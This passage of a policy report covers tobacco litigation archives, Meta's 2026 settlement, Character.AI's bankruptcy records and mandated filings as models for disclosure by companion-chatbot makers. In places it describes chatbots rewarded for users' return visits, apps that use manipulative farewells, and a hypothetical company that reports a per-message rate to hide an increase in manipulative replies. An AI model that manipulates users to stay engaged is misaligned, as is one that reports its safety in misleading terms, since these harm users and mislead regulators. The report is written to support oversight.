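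It isn't known why Facebook dropped its 2018 audit. Lost engagement appears in the papers as a drawback, but lawsuits do not. Still, a company's lawyers can see that eight years later the proposal was evidence against the people who had wanted to find the problem and fix it, while a competitor that had never raised the question had no such document to produce. A chatbot developer that asked users which of their extra minutes they regretted would be taking the same risk. If every large developer had to run the same study, none would gain an advantage by not asking.

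## Settlements and what becomes of the records

Documents that a company hands over in discovery go to its opponent's lawyers, who usually have to return or destroy their copies when the case ends. The public sees only the few that come up in court. The tobacco files are an exception because the states that settled with the cigarette companies required the companies to publish them.

### How the tobacco files became public

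Minnesota spent almost four years getting the tobacco companies' documents, and its attorney general made their release a condition of settling in May 1998. The settlement opened two depositories to the public for ten years, at the companies' expense. The one in Minneapolis held the American companies' papers, and the one in Guildford, England, held British American Tobacco's.

Later that year, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the largest cigarette companies and two of their industry bodies. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* (He, Takeuchi and Yano, 2010) explains that the agreement required the companies to put the documents on the internet and to keep adding to them until 2010. This opened the documents to people who could not spend weeks in a warehouse in Minneapolis. The companies could still hold back papers they considered privileged or trade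 secrets, or whose release would invade someone's privacy.

In 2006, Judge Kessler ruled against the companies and ordered them to keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years, including documents from later lawsuits over smoking and health. That period ended in 2021, so all three obligations have expired. The files are still easy to read because a library copied them. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) set up a permanent archive in 2002 with money from the American Legacy Foundation, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, which runs it. The Master Settlement Agreement created the foundation, so the companies indirectly paid for the archive.

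The library's independence also helped. British American Tobacco ran the Guildford depository, and Glantz, who has worked with the documents for decades, recalls the company spying on the researchers who used it. A company can learn what researchers are about to publish by seeing what they look up.

### What the archive holds and how researchers use it

Glantz (2024) reported in *UCSF adds 117k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco documents Library* that the tobacco archive held 17,742,311 documents and 103,218,810 pages. One lawyer reading a page a minute, the rate Judge Fitzpatrick assumed in the Minnesota case, would need about 390 years of twelve-hour days to read them.

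The archive is still growing, mainly because of Juul Labs, an e-cigarette maker that settled with North Carolina in 2021 and had to make its files public. Glantz later counted 17,893,389 documents in the archive, about 2.9 million of them from Juul. Juul's settlements with other states added more, and Glantz reports in *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public* that the Juul files numbered 4.9 million by 2026. If the rest of the archive hasn't changed, it now holds about 20 million documents. The UCSF Industry Documents Library expects to eventually have around 7 million from Juul.

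The library also lists publications that cite its collections, which cover several industries. The list had reached 1,209 publications by December 2024 (UCSF Industry Documents Library, 2024), and the UCSF Library counted 20 more academic articles in 2025. Elias and colleagues, for example, used internal papers of this kind to compare what Philip Morris said about addiction with what its scientists thought.

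Researchers usually begin with a few search terms, pick up names and phrases from the results, and search for those in turn. They also look at documents with neighbouring Bates numbers. Lawyers stamp these numbers on pages in the order they produce them, so papers from the same drawer often have numbers close together. Most of what researchers find is irrelevant. In a study by He and colleagues of how Japan Tobacco had tried to sell cigarettes in China, only 39 of the 1,181 documents found by the search were relevant.

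The 2013 study by Tan, Kyriss and Glantz is a good example of what this method can establish. It examined how cigarette companies tried to influence a scientific report. In 1999 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an elite scientific body, how to judge whether a new tobacco product was less harmful. The institute's committees normally kept industry out. The researchers arranged about 1,000 company documents by date and traced how Philip Morris hired consultants to find a way to "enter the IOM process", had its law firm prepare reports on each committee member, and offered its own scientists' help. Lawyers vetted the science the companies supplied. The companies were pleased with the final report, although the researchers accept that the committee might have reached the same conclusions anyway.

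All of this happened after the settlements of 1998. If the companies had published only the files that existed when they settled, nobody could have reconstructed it. A duty to keep adding documents is therefore much more useful than a single release, particularly for a product that changes as often as a chatbot.

The researchers could also check the companies' account against 80 files that the researchers had obtained from the National Academies, the institute's parent organization. Company papers need this check because employees exaggerate their own influence and describe plans that are never carried out.

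### What is missing

The most deliberate gap in the records comes from legal privilege, which the companies used to withhold papers that might show what lawyers told executives about addiction. Researchers see at most a vaguely titled entry in a list. The exception for trade secrets could damage a study of design just as much, because a company would call its recipe a trade secret. The chatbot equivalent of a recipe would be the formula for the reward.

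Other papers no longer exist. Osdene's note about destroying documents at home survives, but an archive can't show how much he destroyed.

Some companies are almost entirely missing from the archives too. Japan Tobacco, the world's third-largest tobacco company when He and colleagues wrote, never signed the Master Settlement Agreement. He and colleagues found few of its papers, and report that Japanese law protected it so well that even the country's courts couldn't demand its internal records. Some of its history is available only because it bought the international business of R.J. Reynolds, an American company that had been sued at home. The same could easily happen with chatbots. American courts can demand OpenAI's files, but a companion app run from a country with no such lawsuits may leave no records in any archive, even if it has more users and worse practices.

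An archive of litigation papers also reflects what lawyers thought to ask for. Minnesota asked about nicotine, so the archive holds plenty of documents on it. A researcher who finds nothing on some other subject can't conclude that the company never considered it.

### The opioid archive

Lawsuits over opioid painkillers have produced a second, similar archive, which suggests that the tobacco files were not a fluke. UCSF built it with Johns Hopkins University. Tavares, Wakefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding pharmaceutical industry coalitions* that it contained 5,402,199 documents in September 2025, while the UCSF Library's review of 2025 lists more than 6 million.

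Tavares and colleagues used it to study the Alliance for Balanced Pain Management, a coalition that the drug company Mallinckrodt founded in 2014, while the company was under federal investigation. The coalition brought in respectable members such as the American Cancer Society and talked about safe use and patients' access to treatment. Internally, Mallinckrodt wanted to set itself apart from other opioid makers and noted how much its reputation had improved. The researchers kept 134 documents from 6,635 search results and cited the 25 most useful.

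The researchers acknowledge that the archive lacks documents that fell outside discovery or the terms of a settlement, and that some documents companies produced in court remain privileged. They also found no evidence that a $25,000 grant to one professional body had anything to do with its joining the coalition. They were right to report this, because readers who already distrust a company tend to assume its payments are bribes.

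The opioid records are more about public relations than design. Opioids were known to be addictive long before anyone sued, and the lawsuits focused largely on how companies had marketed them. A chatbot archive would need far more experiment results and fewer press plans. Juul's files are probably the better model, since they include product design papers, focus groups on flavours and customers' support tickets.

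### Meta's settlement with the states

Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, claiming it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively. Eight days later, Meta and the states filed a *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). The judge approved the settlement the same day (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. One of the states is Tennessee, where a jury had been hearing about Wynter's messages. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

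The settlement runs for ten years and could cost Meta up to $17.1 billion. According to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026), $12 billion of this is guaranteed, and Meta owes the states most of the rest only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent restrictions and take on comparable payments. Meta would then also have to limit teenagers' use further. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

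Over ten years, $17.1 billion comes to $1.7 billion a year, or about 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a group that brings cases against technology companies, called it "a rounding error for Meta" in the discussion that Hendrix published.

The changes to the product may matter more. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. If the rival companies accept similar terms, the limits tighten to one hour a day and no access from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, silence notifications at night and during school, and offer a feed that isn't personalized. The tobacco settlements restricted advertising and opened the files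 but required no comparable product changes, and companies went on designing cigarettes much as before.

### What Meta's auditor can see

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general have to agree on an independent auditor, so Meta can veto any candidate but can't impose its own. The auditor gets access to staff, systems, raw data, and "internal documents and communications", as far as needed to judge whether Meta is carrying out the terms. Lawrence's first impression, that nobody would monitor internal data, was therefore too pessimistic.

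The auditor has that access, however, to check whether Meta keeps its promises, not to investigate past events. Finding out why Facebook dropped its proposed 2018 study of addictive features would be outside the auditor's job, even if the auditor had the planning document. Of the four facts, the auditor may learn a lot about what Meta controls and what its new limits do to teenagers, but much less about what Meta aimed at and knew when it built the features.

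The auditor will write five reports, with summaries for the public. The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee, and if there is a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. Otherwise Meta can ignore the recommendations. The materials are confidential, and their recipients must return or destroy them at the end. Meta must keep for five years any records the auditor reviewed. If the five years start at the review, Meta could discard a document examined in the second year before the ten-year settlement expires, although its other lawsuits would require it to keep anything relevant to them.

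The 1963 Brown & Williamson memo that called nicotine addictive was still secret in the 1980s. Under a five-year retention rule, a company with no other duty to preserve such a memo could have thrown it away long before then.

| Settlement or order | What the public can read | How long the duty lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota settlement, 1998 | Documents from the case, in two depositories | Ten years |
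| Master Settlement Agreement, 1998 | Documents on the internet, with additions | Until 2010 |
| Federal order against the cigarette companies, 2006 | Documents from that case and later ones | 15 years |
| Juul's settlement with North Carolina, 2021 | Juul's documents, in a university archive | The archive is permanent |
| Meta's settlement, 2026 | Summaries of five audit reports | Ten-year settlement |

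California's press release listing the settlement terms doesn't mention a public archive of Meta's documents. The list may be incomplete, but the attorney general promised "real transparency" in the same release, and an archive would have been an obvious thing to mention. The list doesn't mention Meta's AI chatbots either. Its terms cover feeds, notifications, filters and hours spent on Facebook and Instagram, and have little bearing on how a company may train a chatbot. A teenager who reaches the two-hour limit can also open another company's companion app.

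### Was it a good deal?

The states' best argument for settling is speed. California says that Meta will make these changes within months, whereas a verdict could have taken months and an appeal years. The Wisconsin Department of Justice calls the changes more comprehensive than anything a court had previously ordered. New Mexico's experience also supports settling. It fought its own case to the end, but *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that the multistate deal has enforcement provisions that New Mexico failed to get in the court order it won earlier that month. Meta whistleblowers and others told Swift that the auditor was a key element, though none of them thought it perfect.

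Meta (2026) says that the agreement builds on its existing efforts to support teenagers and parents, and that the protections will work fully only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. The second claim has some merit, since a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can still open TikTok. Meta would also benefit from having its rivals bound by the same limits.

Some critics object to what the deal omits. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, points out that it doesn't address infinite scroll, and Jain thinks it relies too much on parents to police products that companies should make safe. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) calls for action on the underlying use of personal data. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* adds that the states gave up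 child-privacy claims over data that Meta needs for its model to detect children under 13. Lawrence, who called the deal a "Trojan horse", also fears that it will make social networks that don't depend on engagement harder to start.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, makes a more basic objection. He wants the company to have to show an independently measured reduction in harm, and a company can comply with every term without achieving one. Suppose 100 teenagers each spend three hours a day on Instagram, and 30 of them have registered as adults. Meta applies the two-hour limit to the other 70. Every teen account complies, but the teenagers' average use falls only to 2.3 hours, because the 30 still spend three hours each. No one would know whether the 70 were sleeping better or watching something else. Wisconsin does say the auditor and the states will assess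 both whether Meta has installed the features and whether they work. The value of the audit will depend heavily on how they measure whether the features work.

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit founded by people who had worked on platform safety, welcomes the auditor but notes that the states seem bound to keep the reports confidential. Parents will probably never see the data behind the summaries. A confidential audit seems too small a concession for what Meta gained by ending the trial in its second week, when James Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media thought "devastating evidence" was emerging. Minnesota also settled its tobacco case before a verdict, but in return it got the files released to the public.

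Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, observes that no party to a settlement gets everything it wanted, and the states may have judged that they could have either quick changes or the files. The files may still come out, because thousands of cases by families and school districts continue and a later settlement could include an archive. The states would still need Meta's documents, but they could perhaps help pay for the archive, since PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the agreement lists permitted uses of the money without requiring any of them.

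### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company can also disappear before anyone has decided what happens to its records. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The bid works out to about $1.30 for each of the 25 million users Browning reports.

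The company says the service will keep running and that users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. Someone who told a chatbot about an affair or a suicide attempt trusted one company with that conversation, and a different company may now own it and want to train models on it. American bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would break a company's privacy policy, but many policies allow the data to pass to whoever buys the business.

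Leaving out minors' data protects them only if the company knows which users are minors. The data of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult may be transferred with the adults' data. Deleting the minors' chats would destroy the best evidence of what the chatbots said to children. A court could have an independent custodian hold a sealed copy for cases such as Kentucky's and delete it when those cases end.

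The sale contract largely determines what happens to the internal records. A buyer normally wants the code, models and technical files that keep the service running. It has less use for old launch reviews or logs of failed experiments, and the staff who could explain them may have left. Bankruptcy halts most private lawsuits against a company, but a state can generally continue a case to enforce its consumer laws, so Kentucky can still demand evidence, though it will get much less if nobody has kept the records.

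Bankruptcy can also make a company's records public. Mallinckrodt filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and its settlement of the opioid claims included a public repository for its documents. Attorney-client privilege is also less secure in bankruptcy, because a trustee who takes over a bankrupt corporation can waive it, as the US Supreme Court held in Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub (1985). If the old managers stay in charge, as they often do during a sale, they keep the power to waive privilege and have little reason to use it.

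The attorneys general could therefore ask that the chats be kept private and the design records be made public, since these are mostly different documents. Reward formulas, retention targets and A/B test results contain only the company's secrets, which lose most of their commercial value within a few years. A failed company has even less need to protect them, although its buyer may still want them kept secret.

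Chats are much harder to publish safely because removing names isn't enough. Suppose a user mentions that she is a nurse in a town of 20,000 and has twins. If one resident in a hundred is a nurse and one nurse in forty has twins, only five people fit. One more detail about her marriage would let her sister-in-law identify her. UCSF has long removed personal details from company papers, but such details make up most of a chat log.

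The two kinds of record sometimes overlap. A launch review may quote a user's conversation to show why a tester was worried, and an archivist can black out the quotation while leaving the tester's explanation readable. Sometimes the conversation itself is the evidence, as with the replies about self-harm in Kentucky's complaint. Researchers could then study it under supervision, on computers that don't let them copy it, or ask the user for permission. This would be slower than searching a public website, and outsiders would be less able to check the results, but it is still better than publishing millions of private conversations or destroying them along with the experiment logs.

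## Reports that companies must file

When a company files design information with a government every year, the government has a copy even if the company later goes bankrupt or destroys its own. The regulator also gets the information without having to sue. Cigarette makers have filed such reports for decades, and outside researchers have found trends in them that the companies had not announced.

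### What cigarette makers report

A 1996 Massachusetts law made cigarette companies report the nicotine yield of each brand every year. To better match how people smoke, the state's smoking-machine test used bigger and more frequent puffs than the ISO test and blocked half of the ventilation holes. The reports also cover features that affect the yield, including filter ventilation and the amount of nicotine in the tobacco. The companies also report yields to the FTC, but without most of this design information.

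The 2009 federal tobacco law, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, requires much more disclosure. Companies must give the FDA the ingredients in each brand and their quantities, along with the "content, delivery, and form" of its nicotine. "Form" covers whether the nicotine is free-base or bound. A company must also notify the FDA at least 90 days before it adds a new additive or increases the amount of an existing one.

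The law also requires companies to hand over documents about the health, toxicological, behavioural or physiological effects of their products. This would probably cover an experiment like the one that offered smokers two levels of nicotine with the same amount of tar, so the FDA could have read about it without spending four years in court as Minnesota did. But companies have to submit these documents without being asked only if they produced them after the law passed in June 2009. The FDA has to request certain other research.

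Most other countries belong to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which the United States has signed but not ratified. Article 9 covers testing and regulating the contents and emissions of cigarettes, and Article 10 covers making manufacturers disclose them to governments. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Addiction Manipulation*, the treaty's guidelines recommend that companies report the ingredients in each brand and that governments restrict ingredients that make tobacco more palatable.

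Filed data can help regulators set limits. *Mandated lowering of toxicants in cigarette smoke* (Burns, Dybing and colleagues, 2008) describes a WHO study group's plan for this. Manufacturers would report toxic chemicals every year, and regulators would then cap the level of each one per milligram of nicotine and finally ban brands above the caps. For NNN, a chemical that causes cancer, the proposed cap was the median of the brands already on sale, so half of them would have met it without any change.

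The study group calculated one set of caps from Philip Morris's international brands and another from figures that companies were legally required to file with Health Canada. The cap for NNN was 0.114 micrograms per milligram of nicotine in the first set and 0.027 in the second. Much of this difference came from the type of tobacco, so applying the Canadian cap elsewhere would have banned most American-style cigarettes. But without filings, a regulator would have had to rely on the companies' claims or run its own expensive tests to learn which levels were achievable.

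### What outsiders found in the filings

In 2007, Gregory Connolly of the Harvard School of Public Health and his colleagues analysed the Massachusetts reports and found that nicotine yields had risen by about 1.1% a year between 1997 and 2005. Yields rose in menthol and non-menthol cigarettes, and in "light" and full-flavour ones. The rise was associated with increases in the tobacco's nicotine content and in the number of puffs per cigarette. Philip Morris attributed the changes to ordinary year-to-year variation.

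The result depends somewhat on the starting year. Measured from 1998 instead of 1997, the rise was 1.6% a year, or about 11% by 2005. Still, random variation doesn't easily explain a rise that occurred in all the main types of cigarette, alongside design changes that would produce it. Later research cited by Tobacco Tactics found a 14.5% increase from 1999 to 2011 and likewise attributed it to the manufacturers.

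The federal filings were harder to interpret. *Trends in Manufacturer-Reported Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes Sold in the United States* (Kuiper, Coats and colleagues, 2020) combined them with retail sales data for 2013 to 2016 and weighted each cigarette's nicotine yield by its sales, so that popular brands counted for more.

| Average yield, weighted by sales (mg per cigarette) | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
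|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cigarettes | 0.903 | 0.915 | 0.839 | 0.938 |
| Menthol | 0.943 | 0.974 | 0.885 | 1.037 |
| Non-menthol | 0.889 | 0.892 | 0.822 | 0.899 |

The average yield rose by 4% over the period, and by 10% for menthol cigarettes. But it fell sharply in 2015 because the companies reported lower yields for Marlboro and Newport, and then rebounded. The filings don't show whether the cigarettes changed or the laboratories measured them differently. A study that ended in 2015 would have reported a 7% fall.

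A weighted average can also rise without any change to a cigarette. Suppose a 0.6 mg brand and a 1.0 mg brand each have half the market, for an average of 0.80 mg. If the stronger brand's share grows to 60%, the average becomes 0.84 mg. Sales of the weakest cigarettes did decline during these years, so changes in what people bought may explain part of the rise. Massachusetts's design information would have helped separate the two explanations.

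The data also had gaps. The FTC and the sales company wrote barcodes in different formats, so Kuiper and colleagues had to match products by brand, length, pack colour and other features. They could find no yield for cigarettes that made up 19.8% of sales. They discarded one product's reported yield of 6.6 mg, more than twice the next highest, as an outlier. No independent laboratory had checked the remaining yields.

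### Project MIX and the missing ammonia

Readers can see when figures are missing or implausible, but a company can also publish a summary that looks complete and leaves out some of what it measured, and readers would have no reason to suspect it.

Philip Morris began planning Project MIX in 1997, when it expected the FDA to regulate its products. It tested 333 additives by adding large mixtures of them to cigarettes at two doses and comparing the smoke with that of a cigarette containing only tobacco. In four journal papers published in January 2002, its scientists concluded that the additives had not made the smoke more toxic. Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues (2011), in *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*, compared these papers with internal documents released through litigation.

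Internal reports from early 1999 include ammonia measurements for all six test cigarettes. Ammonia in the smoke was significantly higher than in the comparison cigarette for three and significantly lower for the two with menthol. The published papers contain no ammonia results, and Wertz and colleagues could not establish why. Because the results were mixed and the effect of ammonia on smokers is in dispute, the omission doesn't prove that Philip Morris was hiding a danger. But it kept readers from judging the results for themselves at a time when the company's use of ammonia was controversial.

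The company also changed how it presented the other chemicals. Its January 1998 plan was to report the amount of each chemical per cigarette. The laboratory then told Philip Morris that the test cigarettes produced about 10% more smoke particles than the comparison cigarette. In October, at the company's request, the laboratory changed the plan to report the amounts per milligram of particles instead.

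Suppose additives raise the amount of a poison from 100 to 115 micrograms per cigarette, and the amount of particles from 10 to 12.8 milligrams. The smoker gets 15% more poison from each cigarette. But the poison per milligram of particles falls from 10 to about 9 micrograms, so a chart of poison per milligram shows a 10% improvement.

The choice of unit greatly affected how many chemicals appeared to increase. Wertz and colleagues found that seven chemicals rose by at least 20% when measured per milligram of particles, 18 when measured per cigarette, and 23 when measured per milligram of nicotine. Philip Morris defended its choice as consistent with its animal tests, in which rats breathed equal amounts of particles. Wertz and colleagues could redo the calculation because the company had also published a table of the amounts per cigarette.

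Their criticism of the rat experiments is less convincing. Most groups had only nine rats, too few to detect modest harm. To estimate what a bigger experiment might have found, they kept the published averages and recalculated the statistics as if each group had 50 rats. The number of significant effects rose from 26 to 194. But averages from nine rats vary a lot by chance, and keeping those averages while raising the group size makes chance differences more likely to look significant. In a simple comparison of two groups with no real difference between them, this method would produce a "significant" difference about 40% of the time. The original experiment was too small to show that the additives were safe, and the recalculation doesn't show that they were harmful.

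An AI company could use the same choice of denominator to make a chatbot look safer. Suppose a user exchanges 100 messages a week with a companion chatbot, and two of its replies are manipulative. After an update, the user exchanges 150 messages a week and gets 2.4 manipulative replies on average. The company could report that the rate had fallen from 2% to 1.6%, although the user now gets 20% more manipulative replies. A regulator would need the counts of messages, users and manipulative replies to notice the increase.

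Wertz and colleagues recommend that regulators demand raw data and every draft of a study's plan, and not let companies avoid disclosure by involving lawyers. The drafts matter because the final plan for Project MIX would not have revealed that the company changed it after seeing early results.

### The FTC's orders to chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that can act as companions. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It has long used the same power to collect cigarette companies' sales and advertising figures.

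The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) asks for most of what an auditor would want. Each company had 45 days to provide a sworn report, including:

- its plans to make chats longer or more frequent, and the features that had this effect or were likely to
- any link it had drawn between engagement and revenue
- monthly figures for the time people spend, including the 95th percentile, which reveals heavy use that an average would hide
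- the tests and standards it used before each launch, and the job titles of those who approved it
- the protective measures it considered and rejected, with its reasons
- research on harm or engagement, explicitly including A/B tests, and concerns that employees had raised

The FTC also counts "extended or excessive use" as a possible harm, so a company can't leave out a study of compulsive use by arguing that nobody was injured. The order requires the company to explain how it trained its models, and a full answer would have to describe the rewards, even though the order doesn't mention reward weights.

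The order's list of companies is weak because it omits Chai, which had published the effect of its reward model on retention, and the makers of Replika, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the three apps that most often used manipulative farewells in the test described earlier. The order is also a single request and does not require companies to report what they do next.

The public may learn little from the answers, because the FTC will publish confidential business information only in aggregated or anonymous form. A finding that four of the seven companies rewarded return visits, for example, would help a legislator but not a parent choosing an app. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings yet. Its earlier study of social media and video services took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024. The inquiry described in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other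 companies over potential AI risks* (2026) is separate.

### California's companion laws

California was one of the first states to regulate companion chatbots, but the reports it requires are narrow. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), companies must file a report with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data online.

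By law, the report "shall include only" these items, which rules out adding engagement data to the same form. Even the number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If it doubles, the app may have twice as many users, more of them may be in distress, or the company may have gotten better at detecting distress. The form doesn't include the number of users, which would at least let readers check the first explanation.

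Earlier drafts of the bill went further. According to a California Legislature analysis, one would have required independent audits and banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement, meaning rewards given to users, not the signals used in training. A later version would have required companies to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally", in the words of another California Legislature analysis, and to publish summaries of audits, according to the California Assembly. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed the bill, and the final law contains none of these provisions. The opposition may have contributed to their removal, but the drafts don't show who asked for each cut.

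A second law, SB 1119, followed in September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires safety plans, and makes companies alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. The version before a Senate committee also required annual independent audits, according to the California Legislature. To enforce a time limit, a company has to record how long each minor spends talking to its chatbot, so it will have the data for a report on heavy use. But none of the duties Lecher describes requires the company to disclose its engagement targets or experiments.

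### Rules elsewhere

Other governments require quite different information, and most of it doesn't reach engagement.

| Rule | What companies must disclose | To whom | Does it reach engagement targets or experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, 2025 | That the chatbot isn't human, at the start and at least every three hours of continued use | Users | No |
| Minnesota's social media law, 2024 | Information about ranking and about large experiments on users | The public | Yes, but for social media |
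| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly risk assessments and audits, with data for approved researchers | The European Commission, with public versions | Partly, where a design could harm users |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents on general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, on request | Training goals, but not experiments on the app |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI, December 2025 | Safety assessments, including user numbers and time spent | Provincial internet regulators | Use, but not expressly experiments |
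| Frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Plans for severe risks, and serious safety incidents | The public and state agencies | No |

Minnesota's law is the closest model for publishing experiments, because it treats the results of large tests on users as information they are entitled to. It covers platforms where people share content with each other, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary one-to-one chatbots. A legislature could extend the same duty to chatbots without creating a new kind of report.

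The Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In 2025, OpenAI reported more EU users than that for ChatGPT's search feature. Most companion apps are far smaller. Character.AI, for example, has 25 million users worldwide.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to report their reward formula. A developer's technical documents must explain what the model is "designed to optimise for", its main design choices, and the reasons for them. But this duty applies to the model, and a company can optimize for engagement outside it. Chai, for example, added its reward model to a freely available chatbot, and documents about that chatbot would have shown nothing unusual.

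China's draft rules would forbid companies to make users' dependence a design goal, and would require a safety assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. This threshold would cover many more companion apps than Europe's. But a ban on a design goal raises the same problem of proof as a lawsuit, since few companies would state in a plan that they want users to become dependent.

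The frontier-AI laws focus on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage these risks, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar purpose. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. A developer could comply with all three laws without telling anyone that it rewards its chatbot for users' return visits.

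### What a useful filing would contain

A filing should begin with the signals that the company rewards in training or in choosing replies, and how much each one counts. Because λ, the weight on return visits in the earlier example, depends on the scales of the scores, a better figure to report is:

relative influence = λ × (spread of return chances) / (spread of quality scores)

The spread is the standard deviation across the replies the chatbot might give to the same message. Suppose λ is 1.5, the chance of a return visit has a spread of 0.05, and the quality score has a spread of 0.15. The relative influence is 1.5 × 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.5, so return visits move the total score half as much as quality does. If the company marked quality out of 100 instead of 1, λ would become 150 and the quality spread 15, but the relative influence would still be 0.5. A regulator could follow this number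 from year to year if the company also reported any change in how it measured quality.

The filing also needs the metrics that managers compared before each major launch, including those for the versions they rejected, because launch decisions can favour return visits whatever the value of λ. For OpenAI's HH update, these metrics would show how far HH led the other versions on return visits and user preference, and whether a less flattering version came close. The filing should also record testers' objections and who overruled them.

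Experiments that raised use and lowered well-being deserve the most detail, but a company shouldn't decide alone which ones to report. If it runs 400 experiments that have no real effect on well-being, about ten will appear to lower it by chance, by the usual statistical standard. The company's filing would look alarming if it included only those ten, or spotless if it left them out as flukes. If the company lists every experiment above a certain size, with its planned measurements and result, a reader can judge whether there are more bad results than chance would produce.

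The list would also have to deal with companies that never measure well-being. A rule could require a survey, like the one on endorsed use described earlier, whenever a large experiment raised weekly use by more than, say, 5%. The company would have to record its plan before seeing the results, so that it couldn't quietly change the denominator as Philip Morris did.

Finally, companies should report material changes between annual filings. The 90 days' notice required for cigarette additives would be impractical for software that changes every week, and it would delay safety fixes. Reporting within 30 days is more realistic for a new reward signal, a large change in the signals' relative influence, or a new rule for sending notifications. OpenAI's addition of thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training would have required such a report. The report would have given the regulator a dated record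 instead of the company's later account, though it wouldn't have stopped the update, which was in use for only a few days.

The cigarette filings also suggest some routine but useful rules. Each version of a chatbot needs a permanent identifier, so that researchers can match a filing to their own tests. Companies should explain missing figures and mark any change in how they measured something, which would have helped researchers interpret the odd yields of 2015. They should also define measures such as retention, which companies calculate in different ways.

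### Objections

Companies will call reward formulas trade secrets, and cigarette makers have won a case with that argument. The 1996 Massachusetts law also required ingredient lists for each brand, which the state could publish if that might reduce risks to public health. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down that part in Philip Morris v. Reilly because it would have taken the companies' secrets without compensation, but the reports on nicotine yields continued.

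The 2009 federal law reduces the problem by keeping trade secrets confidential within the FDA. Chatbot companies could likewise file time spent, launch metrics and summaries of experiments publicly, and their exact formulas confidentially. The drawback is that outside researchers couldn't check the formulas, whereas Connolly and Kuiper could reanalyse yields because they could get the data. But formulas go out of date quickly, so the regulator could release them after about three years. Chai published its method and results voluntarily, which suggests that such disclosure doesn't always ruin a company.

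The objection about compelled speech is more serious in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. The same court also blocked a separate requirement that companies write reports on the risk that their designs would expose children to harmful material. It treated those reports as compelled speech even though they would have gone to the state and not the public.

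Courts are more willing to uphold disclosure requirements that cover plain facts about a company's own product. Requiring a company to report the number of minutes, the weight of a signal or the result of a test is therefore safer than requiring it to say whether its chatbot is manipulative. Even factual requirements aren't certain to be upheld, because the main precedent concerned advertising, and a company might argue that "well-being" is a contested idea. The regulator could reduce that risk by specifying the survey questions and requiring only the answers.

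Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety could produce a patchwork of rules that are hard to comply with and do little for children. Ambrose favours transparency, so the warning mostly supports creating a single form that every state accepts. Requiring reports only from companies with a minimum number of users would spare small companies, but the minimum should be much lower than Europe's 45 million, which would exempt most companion apps.

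Reporting is perhaps most likely to fail because nobody reads the filings. For years, companies filed cigarette yield data with large gaps with the FTC, and researchers elsewhere had to find the trend. A chatbot regulator would need staff who can analyse experiments, the power to fine companies for incomplete answers, and a public dataset that outsiders can check. Comparing filings with outside tests could catch some errors, but a false reward weight could look plausible on the form, and finding it would require someone who can inspect the training code.

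## Auditors with access to training and experiment records

If a company files a false reward weight, an auditor with access to the training code can look up the real one. How much more the auditor can establish depends on what else the company lets them see, which until recently was usually very little.

### What each kind of access can establish

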